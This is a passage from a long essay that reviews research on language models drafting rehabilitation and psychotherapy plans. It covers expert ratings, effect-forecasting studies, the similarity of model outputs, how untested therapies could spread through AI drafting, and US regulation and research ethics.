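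Agreement was much higher in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models in Personalized Rehabilitation Programs* (Gürses, Özüdoğru and colleagues, 2025). Three physiotherapists agreed on a programme for each of 40 patients with knee osteoarthritis, and ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced wrote programmes from the same assessments. Gürses and colleagues compared the programmes on 50 items, such as cold packs, balance exercises and the criteria for moving to the next phase. They reported 74% agreement with the physiotherapists for ChatGPT-4o and 70% for Gemini.

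An item counted toward the 74% if the model and the physiotherapists recommended it to a similar share of the 40 patients, so the figure doesn't show how much of a typical patient's treatment would have been the same. If the physiotherapists had prescribed an exercise to 20 patients and the model had prescribed it to the other 20, the item would have counted as perfect agreement, even though they disagreed about every patient. Differences that weren't statistically significant also counted as agreement. For example, the physiotherapists specified a dose of electrical muscle stimulation in the second phase for 35 patients, and ChatGPT-4o did so for 29.

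In the first phase, the physiotherapists recommended ultrasound treatment for 5% of patients, ChatGPT-4o for 52.5% and Gemini for 82.5%. The physiotherapists recommended hip mobilisation exercises for 85% of patients, ChatGPT-4o for 27.5% and Gemini for 20%. The models came close to the physiotherapists on treatments that nearly every patient receives, such as cold packs and thigh-strengthening exercises. The models had evidently learned the core of standard treatment but differed from the physiotherapists on what to add to it.

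### Expert ratings of rehabilitation plans

Experts can also judge a plan directly, so more than one plan can count as good. Cali, Yorukoglu and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT-generated rehabilitation programs in sports physiotherapy*, asked GPT-4.1 for a six-week programme for each of five sports injuries. Two physiotherapists with over 20 years' experience, who did not know which model had written the programmes, rated them from 1 to 5 on accuracy, choice of exercises, progression and practical use.

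The average score was 3.85, but scores varied widely. A programme for a healed collarbone fracture got a perfect 5.00, and one for a basketball player eight weeks after knee surgery to reconstruct the anterior cruciate ligament (ACL) got 1.88.

The knee programme was as neatly laid out as the others, but it contained nothing to protect the new ligament, and it moved the player on after set periods instead of after strength or hop tests. It ended with a return to sport about 14 weeks after the operation, without mentioning that a safe return usually takes 6 to 12 months or longer. One of the two physiotherapists considered the exercises unsafe as written.

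Cali and colleagues asked for a six-week plan for every injury, and six weeks suits a healed collarbone much better than a reconstructed knee. The request therefore explains part of the gap. But a good physiotherapist given the same request would have pointed out that the player could not be ready for basketball in six weeks.

The school counsellor's request had a similar flaw. The counsellor specified eight sessions but didn't say how the pupil died, and the assistant wrote eight sessions without asking. An assistant that accepts every assumption in a request can produce a well-organised plan for the wrong treatment, and the organisation makes the mistake harder to notice.

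The problem is probably not a lack of relevant facts. In *GPT-4 outperforms junior expert physical therapists in sports medicine rehabilitation*, Hamrin Senorski, Piussi and colleagues (2026) put 53 questions to GPT-4, an older model than the one that wrote the knee programme. Three physiotherapists with six to eight years' experience divided the same questions among themselves. All the answers were a few sentences long, and three senior experts compared them without knowing which were GPT-4's.

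The experts unanimously preferred GPT-4's answers on 26 of the 53 questions when the answers were meant for patients (49%, although the abstract gives 55%) and on 34 when they were meant for physiotherapists. Counting majority votes as well raises these figures to 43 and 48. The three experts were also authors of the paper, which is a weakness, but the margin is large.

GPT-4 did especially well on ACL rehabilitation. The questions on that subject included which tests an athlete should pass before returning to sport, and the GPT-4.1 programme left such tests out. A model may therefore answer a direct question correctly but fail to use the same knowledge when it writes a plan. This comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on a single knee programme and on different raters. Still, it is a good reason for practitioners to question an assistant about its draft as well as read it.

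### Expert ratings of psychotherapy plans

Psychotherapy plans have scored lower. Tan, Cervin and colleagues (2025), in *AI meets psychology*, gave seven models from mid-2024 three cases from textbooks and journals: a woman with depression, a man with social anxiety, and a client whose work and marriage had led to burnout. Five clinical psychologists rated the answers to 12 requests about each case from 1 to 5, where 3 meant acceptable. For treatment planning, the models' average ratings ranged from 2.53 to 3.13, and only ChatGPT-4 averaged above 3.

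The psychologists gave several reasons in their comments. Some plans included six questionnaires for the client to fill in at every session. Many contained long lists of interventions with little explanation of why the client needed them, which the psychologists called a "scatter gun approach", and many allowed too little time for improvement. Some scheduled work on traumatic memories before the client had learned to manage strong emotions. The counsellor's draft avoids this last mistake by putting work on managing emotions first.

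The five psychologists barely agreed about which answers were better. The intraclass correlation, which measured how alike groupmates are in the trial calculation for the grief group, here measures agreement between raters. It was 0.023, so only about 2% of the variation in scores reflected differences between answers that the psychologists agreed on. For the two physiotherapists who rated the sports programmes, it was 0.84.

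This contrast may arise partly because the sports programmes ranged from excellent to poor, while the models' answers about therapy may have been much alike, leaving raters few differences to agree on. But some of the psychologists were also consistently harsher than others. These ratings can't show which of the seven models plans best, and Tan and colleagues found no significant differences between them.

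The ratings also cannot show that models plan worse than people, because the psychologists saw no human plans. Behnad and Hodjat (2025) included human plans in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Therapy Supervisors are Interchangeable*. Seven groups of five licensed therapists each spent an hour on a treatment plan for a written case. GPT-4o wrote three plans, averaging less than 30 seconds each. A team of GPT-4 agents, each acting as a specialist in a different therapy, wrote three more. Five clinical supervisors then rated all 13 plans without knowing who had written them.

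The plans by five therapists working together averaged 3.13 out of 5, only a little above "satisfactory". GPT-4o's plans averaged 3.19 and the GPT-4 team's 2.92. The lower scores in the other study therefore seem less damning, because the psychologists who gave them might not have rated human plans much above 3 either.

The results don't justify the word "interchangeable", though. The GPT-4 team did significantly worse than the therapists, and three plans are too few to show that GPT-4o matches them. The statistical tests also appear to use the average score on each of the six rating criteria as their data, which hides how much GPT-4o's plans might differ from one another.

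Behnad and Hodjat also had every plan rewritten in the same style, order and length before the supervisors saw it. This hid each plan's origin but may have removed details that make one plan more usable than another.

### What scores miss

Raters sometimes describe problems that their scores don't reflect. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) studied an internet-based course of cognitive behavioural therapy in which people with persistent physical symptoms exchange written messages with a therapist. The researchers invented five patient messages and collected two replies to each, one from a psychologist and one from Llama 3.1 70B, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers. They gave the model a summary of the treatment protocol.

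Fifty-four clinicians rated the model's replies 4.00 out of 5 for overall quality and the psychologists' replies 3.96. The model's replies also scored slightly higher on empathy. In their comments, however, clinicians described the model's replies as polished but generic, and sometimes too sympathetic or too reluctant to challenge the patient. Some thought this could reinforce avoidance, which cognitive behavioural therapy often tries to reduce. If they are right, a reply can score well on empathy and still be worse treatment. But only 30 of the 54 clinicians commented, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to do so.

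Most of these studies tested what a model writes on its own, whereas in co-design a practitioner decides what to keep. *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism* (2024) came closer to ordinary practice. It randomly assigned 30 special education teachers to write goals for children's individualized education programs with or without ChatGPT. Both groups received written guidelines on good goals, and the ChatGPT group also received a handout on using the tool.

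The teachers with ChatGPT wrote significantly better goals. A larger share of their goals was about communication, social skills, movement and self-care, and a smaller share was about early academic skills and behaviour. ChatGPT therefore seems to have influenced what the teachers planned to teach as well as how they phrased it. The trial can't show whether this was good or bad for the children, because it didn't compare their progress.

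### Old models and a missing trial

| Study | Model | Texts judged | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoue and colleagues | GPT-4 | 5 stroke programmes | Published programmes |
| Gürses and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced | Programmes for 40 knee patients | Programmes agreed by three physiotherapists |
| Cali and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 5 sports injury programmes | None |
| Hamrin Senorski and colleagues | GPT-4 | Short answers to 53 questions | Three physiotherapists' answers |
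| Tan and colleagues | Seven models from mid-2024 | Answers to 12 requests on each of 3 cases | None |
| Behnad and Hodjat | GPT-4o, a team of GPT-4 agents | 13 treatment plans | Seven groups of therapists |
| Lamm and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 10 replies to patients | Psychologists' replies |
| *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism* | ChatGPT | Goals written by 30 teachers | Teachers without ChatGPT |

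The newest model these studies tested, GPT-4.1, came out in 2025, and most of the others are several generations behind the assistants that practitioners use now. Cali and colleagues cite expert panels that found newer versions of ChatGPT wrote more detailed and consistent exercise programmes than older versions did. Today's assistants would probably score higher than the models tested, and might well include the missing precautions for the knee.

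But a better model doesn't change what the scores measure. Expert reviewers are good at spotting plans that contradict what the field already knows, such as one that sends a player back to basketball too early. As models make fewer of these mistakes, the scores will depend more on reviewers' guesses about what helps. Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, warned of a likely gap between simulating therapy skills and using them to relieve suffering. They were writing mainly about software that delivers therapy, but a good written plan doesn't guarantee that a client will feel better either.

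A trial could measure that distance directly by having practitioners deliver an AI-designed programme and comparing their clients with others. A limited search of the research databases PubMed and arXiv found no such trial. The closest studies test software that interacts with users directly. For example, *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised study of stress support that a system generates to fit each user's situation.

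Another, *Bloom* (2025), shows why outcomes need measuring separately. It randomly assigned 54 people to use an exercise app with or without an AI coach for four weeks. People with the coach reported stronger beliefs that their activity was good for their health, but their wearable devices showed no clear advantage in activity. With about 27 people in each group, a study has 80% power only for differences of about 0.76 SD or more, so *Bloom* could easily have missed a useful effect on activity. A practitioner relying on what clients say could easily take the change in belief for success.

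### Looking for new techniques in simulated therapy

An assistant that could invent a better therapy would be more useful than one that copies standard treatment well. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program that had improved at the board game Go by playing against itself, made a move that surprised experts and turned out to be strong. In *Conversational Self-Play for Discovering and Understanding Psychotherapy Approaches*, Kampman, Xing and colleagues (2025) asked whether self-play could also discover new ways of doing therapy.

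Researchers had one copy of GPT-4o play a therapist and another play a client with depression, at one of five levels of severity. They ran 500 sessions, 100 at each level, and each session had ten rounds of text messages. The instructions let the therapist use any approach or make up its own. A separate model then classified the transcripts by their main approach and technique.

The simulated therapist mostly used four well-known approaches, including cognitive behavioural therapy and solution-focused brief therapy, which concentrates on what the client wants and what already works. With severely depressed clients, it listened more and used the solution-focused approach less. Kampman and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly reproduced known techniques.

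The method would have had trouble recognising a new technique, because the model that read the transcripts sorted them into known categories and could easily have filed it under the nearest one. Kampman and colleagues suggest looking for unusual transcripts instead, or having people read them. That would make new techniques easier to spot, but it wouldn't show whether they work.

A computer can simulate Go exactly, and every game ends with a winner, so AlphaGo could find out whether a surprising move helped it win. The simulated therapy had no score, and GPT-4o did not learn from one session to the next. The researchers could add a score, for example by asking the simulated client whether the session helped, and train GPT-4o to raise it. But that would teach it to please a simulated client, which is useful only if real clients respond the same way.

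This could easily go wrong because the client's reactions were written into its instructions. A professional counsellor instructed it to resist suggestions, to express disappointment if the therapist dismissed its struggles, and to respond with frustration if the therapist gave advice before asking questions. A therapist trained on this client would soon learn to ask questions first. That may be sound practice, but the training would only have recovered what was already in the instructions. The counsellor also judged the transcripts realistic enough, but that judgement doesn't show what would change a client's mood.

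Kampman and colleagues present the work as a way to generate hypotheses for real-world testing, and for that purpose it is harmless and inexpensive. They also propose using it to find a therapy's core components by removing one technique at a time and comparing the simulated outcomes, as in a dismantling trial but without real clients. This could work only if models can predict how changes to an intervention affect people.

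### Forecasting the effect of an intervention

In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict the effects of interventions, using two completed trials of ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination. In the Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 8,286 adults to a control group or one of five treatments, including a payment of 200 kronor (about $24) for getting vaccinated. In the Ghanaian trial, they assigned whole villages to one of four short videos, two of which offered cash. Official records showed who was vaccinated, so the results didn't depend on what people said they would do.

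For each participant, a model received a description of the trial, the person's questionnaire answers and their assigned treatment. It then estimated the probability that this person would get vaccinated. The predicted effect of the payment is essentially the average probability for simulated people who were offered it minus the average for those who were not.

Batistoni and colleagues used GPT-4o and four smaller models that anyone can download. They tried the smaller models as released, and also after extra training on one of three sets of data:

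- 87,680 records from other vaccination experiments and surveys
- a pilot sample containing a fifth of the trial's own participants
- the other studies first and then the pilot

All the predictions were tested on the 60% of participants whom none of the models had trained on. Among those people, the Swedish payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The four models trained on other studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Across all five Swedish treatments, these models' typical errors ranged from 8 to 19 points, while chance variation in the human data could explain an error of only about 3.5 points.

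For three of the four models, differences in how the treatments were worded explained 61–72% of the variation in predictions, but they explained only 0.2% of the variation in what people did. Therapy protocols usually come with a persuasive account of why they should work, so a model that gives too much weight to wording would probably overrate them.

Training on the pilot made the models look much more accurate, with more than four fifths of their predicted vaccination rates within chance variation of the real ones. But the models trained only on the pilot estimated the payment's effect at 1.6 to 2.8 points, roughly copying the 1.6-point difference in the pilot. Their typical error across the Swedish treatments was 2.3 to 3.0 points, while predicting no effect for every treatment would have given an error of 2.3 points.

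The Ghanaian pilot was even more misleading because it had only ten or eleven villages per treatment. The larger cash offer appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points in the pilot, but it raised vaccination by 11.2 points among the people held back for the test. The models trained on the pilot mostly learned the names of villages with high vaccination rates, which was of little use for predicting results in other villages.

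### Why realistic behaviour is not enough

It may seem odd that a model can predict how many people will get vaccinated and still be wrong about the payment. The reason is that an effect is a difference between two averages:

effect = average outcome with the intervention − average outcome without it

A model can predict two rates closely and still miss the difference between them. Suppose 70% of people get vaccinated without a payment and 75% with one. A model that predicts 72% in both cases is within 3 points of each rate, but it predicts that the payment has no effect when the payment actually raises vaccination by 5 points.

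Predicting individuals well doesn't solve this, because most of the differences between people existed before the intervention. In Sweden, the models trained on the pilot could partly predict who would get vaccinated, but nearly all of this accuracy came from four questions about attitudes to vaccines. A standard statistical method using the same four answers did about as well. Someone's attitude to vaccines helps predict whether they will get one, but it is a poor guide to whether 200 kronor will change their mind. Batistoni and colleagues calculate that a 5-point effect changes their measure of individual accuracy by only about 0.002, so a model can miss the effect entirely and still appear accurate.

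In the grief group, a model might correctly predict that the dead pupil's closest friends will still be the most distressed after eight weeks, and might even write a convincing account of what each would say in the fourth meeting. Neither would show whether retelling had left these friends better or worse off than a plain supportive group would have. Each pupil attends only one of the two groups, and most writing about bereaved teenagers describes what happened to them without a fair comparison.

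*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the same argument using GPT, Gemini and Claude models and 11 interventions meant to change people's views on climate change. One intervention told people that 99% of expert climate scientists agree the Earth is warming because of human activity, and another had them write about the effects of climate change on their own community. The paper scores the models separately on individual answers and on treatment effects, which is also the right way to test a simulated client.

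### How far these results reach

Some predictions appeared accurate. GPT-4o put the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, very close to the actual result, but the trial's results were public before GPT-4o was trained, so it may have been repeating them. It also predicted that the smaller cash offer in Ghana would lower vaccination by 5.5 points, but the offer raised vaccination by 13.3 points. Two of the smaller models had the Swedish paper in their training data and did not reproduce its findings, so having seen a result doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

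Tests of forecasts about therapy will have the same problem, because an assistant that correctly says debriefing doesn't prevent PTSD may only be repeating published reviews. Its answer therefore doesn't show that it can predict the effects of the counsellor's draft, for which there are no results.

The study is also less conclusive about some models than others. In Sweden, the four models trained on other studies had errors far too large to be chance. In Ghana, where the trial measured the effects much less precisely, only one of the four had an error too large to be chance. In both trials, the models trained on the pilot had errors small enough that even a perfect forecast could have had them, so the results can't show whether these models had learned anything about the effects.

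Therapy is also very different from vaccination, and its effects are probably harder to predict. Getting vaccinated is a single decision, and a payment is a simple intervention. A course of therapy lasts for weeks, its effect depends partly on who delivers it, and clients in a group influence one another. On the other hand, GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other models were small, so current models may do considerably better. Batistoni and colleagues also had each model play one participant at a time, rather than asking it to estimate the effect of the whole trial as an expert. The expert approach may work better, and it is closer to what a counsellor would ask an assistant to do.

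Even mediocre forecasts could be useful, because researchers can afford to test only a few of a programme's possible versions. Batistoni and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recovered the main effects of some experiments but sometimes overestimated their size. If models could do the same for therapies, researchers could use them to choose which versions to test first. A wrong forecast would waste some research money, but it would not by itself expose clients to an untested programme.

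Batistoni and colleagues recommend that researchers record a model's forecasts before a trial begins and use models whose training data are known. Recording forecasts would be easy for therapies, because research teams already register many trials in advance. The forecasts should have to beat a prediction of no effect, as in the vaccination study, and also the average effect in earlier trials of similar programmes, which a practitioner could look up without a model.

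## How AI could change the spread of untested therapies

Debriefing needed an inventor, training courses and more than a decade to reach banks, schools and police forces. The grief group could spread without any of these, because any counsellor with the same problem can ask an assistant for a programme. The case for expecting AI to make the spread of untested therapies worse has five premises:

1. A polished protocol used to take months to write and now takes minutes.
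2. Readers take polish as a sign of expertise.
3. Practitioners who ask similar questions get similar designs, so one flaw can appear in many clinics at once.
4. Such a design has no founder, name or training body, so nobody is in a position to test, correct or recall it.
5. Designs multiply faster than researchers can run trials.

Some of these have much better support than others, and the claims about similar designs and too few trials partly work against each other.

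### Faster drafts and a thin record of their use

Assistants clearly write protocols faster than people do, but it is less clear how many more untested protocols reach clients as a result. The best large dataset on output concerns scientists. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of AI writing in abstracts posted to three online archives. Once a scientist's abstracts showed such signs, the scientist's output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the archive, relative to similar scientists whose abstracts did not. AI may not have caused the whole rise, since people with a lot to write may be quicker to take it up. Even if it did, the rise is far smaller than the saving in drafting time, presumably because research involves much besides writing. Running a group also involves more than writing a protocol, since a counsellor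 still has to find a room, a free hour and willing parents.

There is little evidence of people sharing or selling therapy materials made with AI. Speech and Language Kids' *Using AI to Generate Custom Materials for Speech/Language Therapy* tells therapists that they can create new materials "all day long", but warns that AI makes things up. Inkfluence AI's *For Therapists & Counselors* encourages therapists to sell workbooks on sites such as Etsy for $12 to $39 each. The company is advertising its own product, so this is evidence only that it hopes for a market in AI-written workbooks.

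The evidence from schools is better. Altavena (2026), in *We found what looked like AI slop on Teachers Pay Teachers*, reported apparently AI-made lessons on a website where teachers sell materials to one another. The company then announced a ban on AI-generated resources. Downes (2026), in *Teachers Pay Teachers curriculum marketplace to ban AI-generated curriculum resources*, doubts that the company can detect them reliably. But nobody seems to have counted the AI-written therapy protocols in circulation or followed one from clinic to clinic. There is therefore strong evidence that AI speeds up drafting, but only weak evidence that it makes untested therapies spread more widely.

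### What readers infer from polish

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues. The writers then received AI-written versions, which they could edit until the text reflected their opinions. Other people rated both versions without knowing which was which. The AI versions made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale and considerably better educated.

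Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded sure gained fewer than 3. If the same holds for protocols, a novice's draft would benefit more than an expert's, and readers would lose a clue that helped them tell the two apart.

That clue already seems to be failing in science. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication after peer review in papers without signs of AI use, but with a lower chance in AI-assisted papers.

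Polished writing can also make the person who asked for a draft less likely to edit it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers who didn't know where the abstracts came from thought the AI-written ones were closer to finished and intended to change them less. The writers in the political study edited the AI's paragraphs only 23% of the time. Nearly all psychologists who use AI say they review or edit its output, but they can easily review a draft without changing it.

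None of these readers was a therapist judging a treatment protocol, so the evidence, though good for readers in general, is only indirect for practitioners. The clinicians who rated replies to patients for Lamm and colleagues also complained that polished text was generic.

### A thousand counsellors on the same day

A thousand counsellors in a thousand schools could ask an AI to design a grief group on the same day. This differs from one counsellor writing a programme that colleagues copy.

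Copying takes time because each school has to get the file from another. The schools end up with much the same text and usually know who sent it, so a warning can follow the same route. Searching for an unusual sentence from the text would also find many of the copies.

With parallel generation, counsellors each get the therapy from the same model instead of sending it to one another. A thousand counsellors can produce a thousand files in a day, with different titles and wording, and each regards one of them as their own work. If two of them compare notes and find the same order of sessions, they may take this as a sign that both got it right, when the sessions match because both asked the same model.

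Suppose all the drafts include the three retelling meetings and each group has ten pupils. Then 10,000 pupils go through the retelling in one term, about twenty times as many as a proper trial would need. If retelling raises the share of pupils who become seriously worse from 2% to 5%, as in the earlier calculation, it harms 300 extra pupils. Yet about 60% of groups (0.95¹⁰) would have no pupil who becomes seriously worse, so most counsellors would see nothing wrong. Most of the others would see one pupil get worse and could reasonably blame the bereavement.

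Similarity makes very large failures possible, but it doesn't by itself raise the expected amount of harm. Suppose one in ten plausible designs has a dangerous flaw. If the counsellors at 1,000 schools choose their designs independently, about 100 schools get a flawed one. If one model effectively chooses for everyone, there is a one in ten chance that all 1,000 schools get a flawed design and a nine in ten chance that none do. The average is 100 schools in both cases.

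Similar designs are also easier to test, because researchers can learn something about all thousand drafts from one trial if the drafts are nearly the same. If the drafts are all different, researchers can't keep up, but no single flaw reaches every school. The danger of similarity and the danger of too many designs therefore can't both apply in full. The worst case would be drafts that share a flaw but look different enough that nobody recognises them as one design.

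### How alike the drafts would be

Language models may well produce that worst case. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

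In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither study compared the models with people. About 80% of the models' metaphors for time in the newer study involved a river, but people often use that metaphor too.

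*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared maths problems and comments on pupils' essays written by six models with problems from a published curriculum and comments by 61 teachers. The models' maths problems were 41% to 112% more alike in meaning than the human ones, and their comments were 27% to 50% more alike. The maths figures probably exaggerate the gap, because curriculum writers plan a varied set of problems for different lessons, while each model wrote its problems one at a time from a summary of the unit.

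Calculation exercises made up 81% of the models' maths problems and 49% of those written by people. Instructions to be more varied reduced the models' share to 64%, but much of the new variety was in wording and numbers, and problems in which pupils analyse someone's reasoning stayed rare. Similarly, a thousand grief programmes could differ in their titles, examples and breathing exercises but share the same three weeks of retelling.

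Exercise plans are closer to a therapy protocol. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (Lee, 2026) reports a test in which three models each wrote 20 plans for each of six people. Each model's plans for the same person had an average similarity of 0.90 to 0.96. GPT-4.1 never produced the same text twice, yet its plans scored 0.955, so a search for matching text would have missed how similar they were. But Lee used identical requests and a setting that minimises randomness, and counsellors using an ordinary chatbot would do neither.

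The exercise dose varied more than the general approach. For healthy adults, GPT-4.1 most often prescribed exercise four days a week and Claude Sonnet 4.6 six. *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), an earlier study of a single model, also found that intensity varied between otherwise very similar plans.

In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *More details, less variability?* (2025), a mother asked GPT-4 four times for a fitness and weight-loss programme for her 15-year-old son. Eleven experts gave the four programmes nearly equal average scores, from 14.7 to 15.2 out of 20, although the exercises and their intensity differed. Equal ratings don't show that two programmes are the same. GPT-4 sometimes responded to this short request by asking for more information first, which the counsellor's assistant did not do.

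The fairest comparison with human disagreement comes from cancer care. *The imitation game* compared treatment recommendations for five sarcoma cases from 21 specialist centres with 21 answers from each of four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same recommendation all 21 times in every case, while agreement among the centres never exceeded about 62%. But DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 had a median agreement of only 48%. Newer models also vary. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, repeating a question changed the treatment advice in 13% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro and 23% for GPT-5.2. The similarity of the thousand drafts would therefore depend a good deal on which assistant the counsellors use.

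Models from different companies also behave in similar ways. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) compared three recent models with human therapists in sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy and related approaches. When the models continued real sessions, all three asked more questions than the therapists did. When they led simulated sessions from the start, they almost never began teaching a skill. The models also rarely explained the problem to the client, except for one model in the simulated sessions. These findings may have little bearing on protocols, since they concern live conversation and the counsellor's written draft has two whole meetings of skills.

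Shared errors also make a second assistant a weak check on the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common.

Real counsellors would word their requests differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request cut the share of answers using the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, without clearly raising the number of different ideas. Shared templates could have the opposite effect. Therapists can get such templates from sources such as Sentio University's *Free Safe & Ethical Use of AI Course for Mental Health Professionals*.

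The evidence is fairly strong that a single assistant repeats the same broad structure across its designs, and moderate that different assistants produce similar designs. Whether this holds for therapy protocols is still an open question, but a small study could test it. Researchers could collect a few hundred requests in counsellors' own words, send them to several assistants, and count how many drafts include group retelling and how many first check which pupils are struggling.

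### Who could recall a design

A therapy is easier to criticise when it has a widely known name. Guideline writers could advise against debriefing, and Colorado could ban rebirthing, because people knew what those words meant. Guideline writers can't warn counsellors about a programme that has a different title in every school.

The lack of a founder is less clearly bad. Founders and training bodies can pay for research, but they also have a stake in the therapy. A counsellor who spent a minute on a draft can drop it without losing a career or business.

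Nobody owns a design that spreads through parallel generation, but it could be corrected centrally, unlike one that spreads by copying. The company behind an assistant could change how it answers every later request for a grief group, whereas nobody could have changed every debriefing session at once. The change would not reach drafts already in use unless someone had recorded where they came from. The company would also have to learn of the harm first, and the thousand counsellors have no obvious reason to report it to the company.

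### More designs than trials

One trial of the grief group would take at least five months, while a counsellor using AI could generate fifty variants of it in an afternoon. Designs therefore almost certainly outnumber trials, but this was true before AI, because practitioners have always had more ideas than researchers could test. Nobody has measured how many untested designs reach clients, which matters more than how many exist.

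Companies with far more money than a school counsellor often don't test their products either. *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* (Apfel, 2026) describes a review of ten vendors of school curricula and educational software, only one of which had independent evidence that its AI features improved learning.

### Improvisation, convention and cheaper research

The alternative to an AI-drafted therapy is often another untested plan, because clinicians have always improvised, and they often disagree with one another. In *Widely Available Large Language Models Are Not a Reliable Source*, six doctors all chose the same treatment in only 15% of 40 fictional shoulder cases, while two ChatGPT answers matched in 70%, though the real gap is smaller because six people are less likely to all agree than two answers are to match. AI drafts could still spread untested therapies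 further, because an improvised session usually stays with one therapist, who can change course when a client looks upset, whereas a document with eight timed agendas is easy for someone else to deliver and encourages them to keep going.

For common problems with well-known professional guidelines, a conventional draft may also follow those guidelines more closely than much routine practice does, so AI drafts could be an improvement on average. Yang and colleagues report that even the mother's short request produced programmes with aerobic exercise, at least two strength sessions a week, a warm-up and a cool-down. They considered this in line with the World Health Organization's advice of at least 150 minutes of activity a week, but that is the minimum for adults. For a 15-year-old, the WHO recommends an average of 60 minutes a day, so both a draft and its reviewers can follow the wrong guideline.

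Convention is a poor guide for the grief group, because retelling soon after a death is a familiar practice from debriefing, which guidelines now reject. A comparison between AI drafts and what the same practitioners would otherwise have done would settle the matter, but none of these studies made one.

The most promising reply to concerns about untested therapies is that AI also makes therapies easier to find, measure and test. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who took up AI cited newer and less well-known work, so a counsellor might also find a tested programme they would otherwise have missed. Baldo and colleagues' automatic classifier agreed with psychologists about what a therapist was doing roughly as well as the psychologists agreed with one another. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs*, a model measured how far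 clients distanced themselves from their problems in their writing, and its measurements predicted their outcomes slightly better than an earlier word-counting method did. Older models were much less dependable at collecting results from published trials. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* found that they gave consistent outcome data across sessions only 45% to 66% of the time.

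These savings could make much larger trials affordable, though not shorter. If half of the thousand counsellors, chosen at random, ran a plain supportive group instead, and all thousand used the same questionnaire, each arm would have 500 groups rather than the 30 needed in the trial described earlier. That would be enough to detect a rise in serious worsening from 2% to 5%. But someone would have to organise the trial before the groups began, and at present nobody would know that the thousand groups existed.

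## Professional review, research ethics and the law

None of the thousand counsellors would need a regulator's permission to run a grief group. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs as products, but talking therapy is a service, which US states regulate mainly by licensing the people who provide it. A licensing board can discipline a therapist who treats a client badly, but it doesn't approve techniques in advance. Surgeons are similarly free to try a new operation, provided it uses no unapproved drug or device.

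It makes some sense to require approval for drugs but not for therapies. Every tablet of a drug is the same, so one set of trials covers them all. Therapists change the wording, order and pace of a therapy for nearly every client, and no agency could approve each change. But this also leaves them free to use a protocol that an AI assistant has just written.

### Where medical-device law begins

Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. In 2024, for example, the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app for adults with depression who also take an antidepressant. Its makers had to submit trial data, whereas a therapist who delivered similar exercises on paper would not have to submit anything.

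Software that only advises a professional may not be subject to medical device law. In 2016 Congress excluded such software if it meets four conditions, and the FDA revised its guidance on those conditions in January 2026. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, and it must support the decisions of a health professional rather than a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

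That last condition is hard to apply to language models, because a model can write a fluent rationale for any plan, and the rationale may not be the reason it produced the plan. It's therefore unclear how much a professional learns from reading it. A company that sells a treatment planner to clinics would have to deal with this problem. The school counsellor's assistant probably raises no question of device regulation, because companies don't usually market general-purpose assistants as treatments. If the FDA did review such a product, it would review the software, not each protocol the software writes.

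### Practice, research and the gap between them

Research ethics might seem a more likely source of oversight, since the draft is an experiment in the everyday sense. The modern rules are based on the Belmont Report (1979), which a US national commission wrote after the Tuskegee syphilis scandal. The report defines practice as interventions designed solely to improve an individual client's well-being, with "a reasonable expectation of success", and research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalisable knowledge. The Common Rule, the US regulation that followed, similarly defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to such knowledge.

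Departing from accepted methods for a client's sake is usually called innovative practice, and it does not fit comfortably under the definition of either practice or research. The Belmont Report states that a procedure is not research merely because it is new or untested. But it also states that radically new procedures should undergo formal research at an early stage, and that bodies such as medical practice committees should insist on this.

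The counsellor could use the draft in three ways, and the rules treat each differently.

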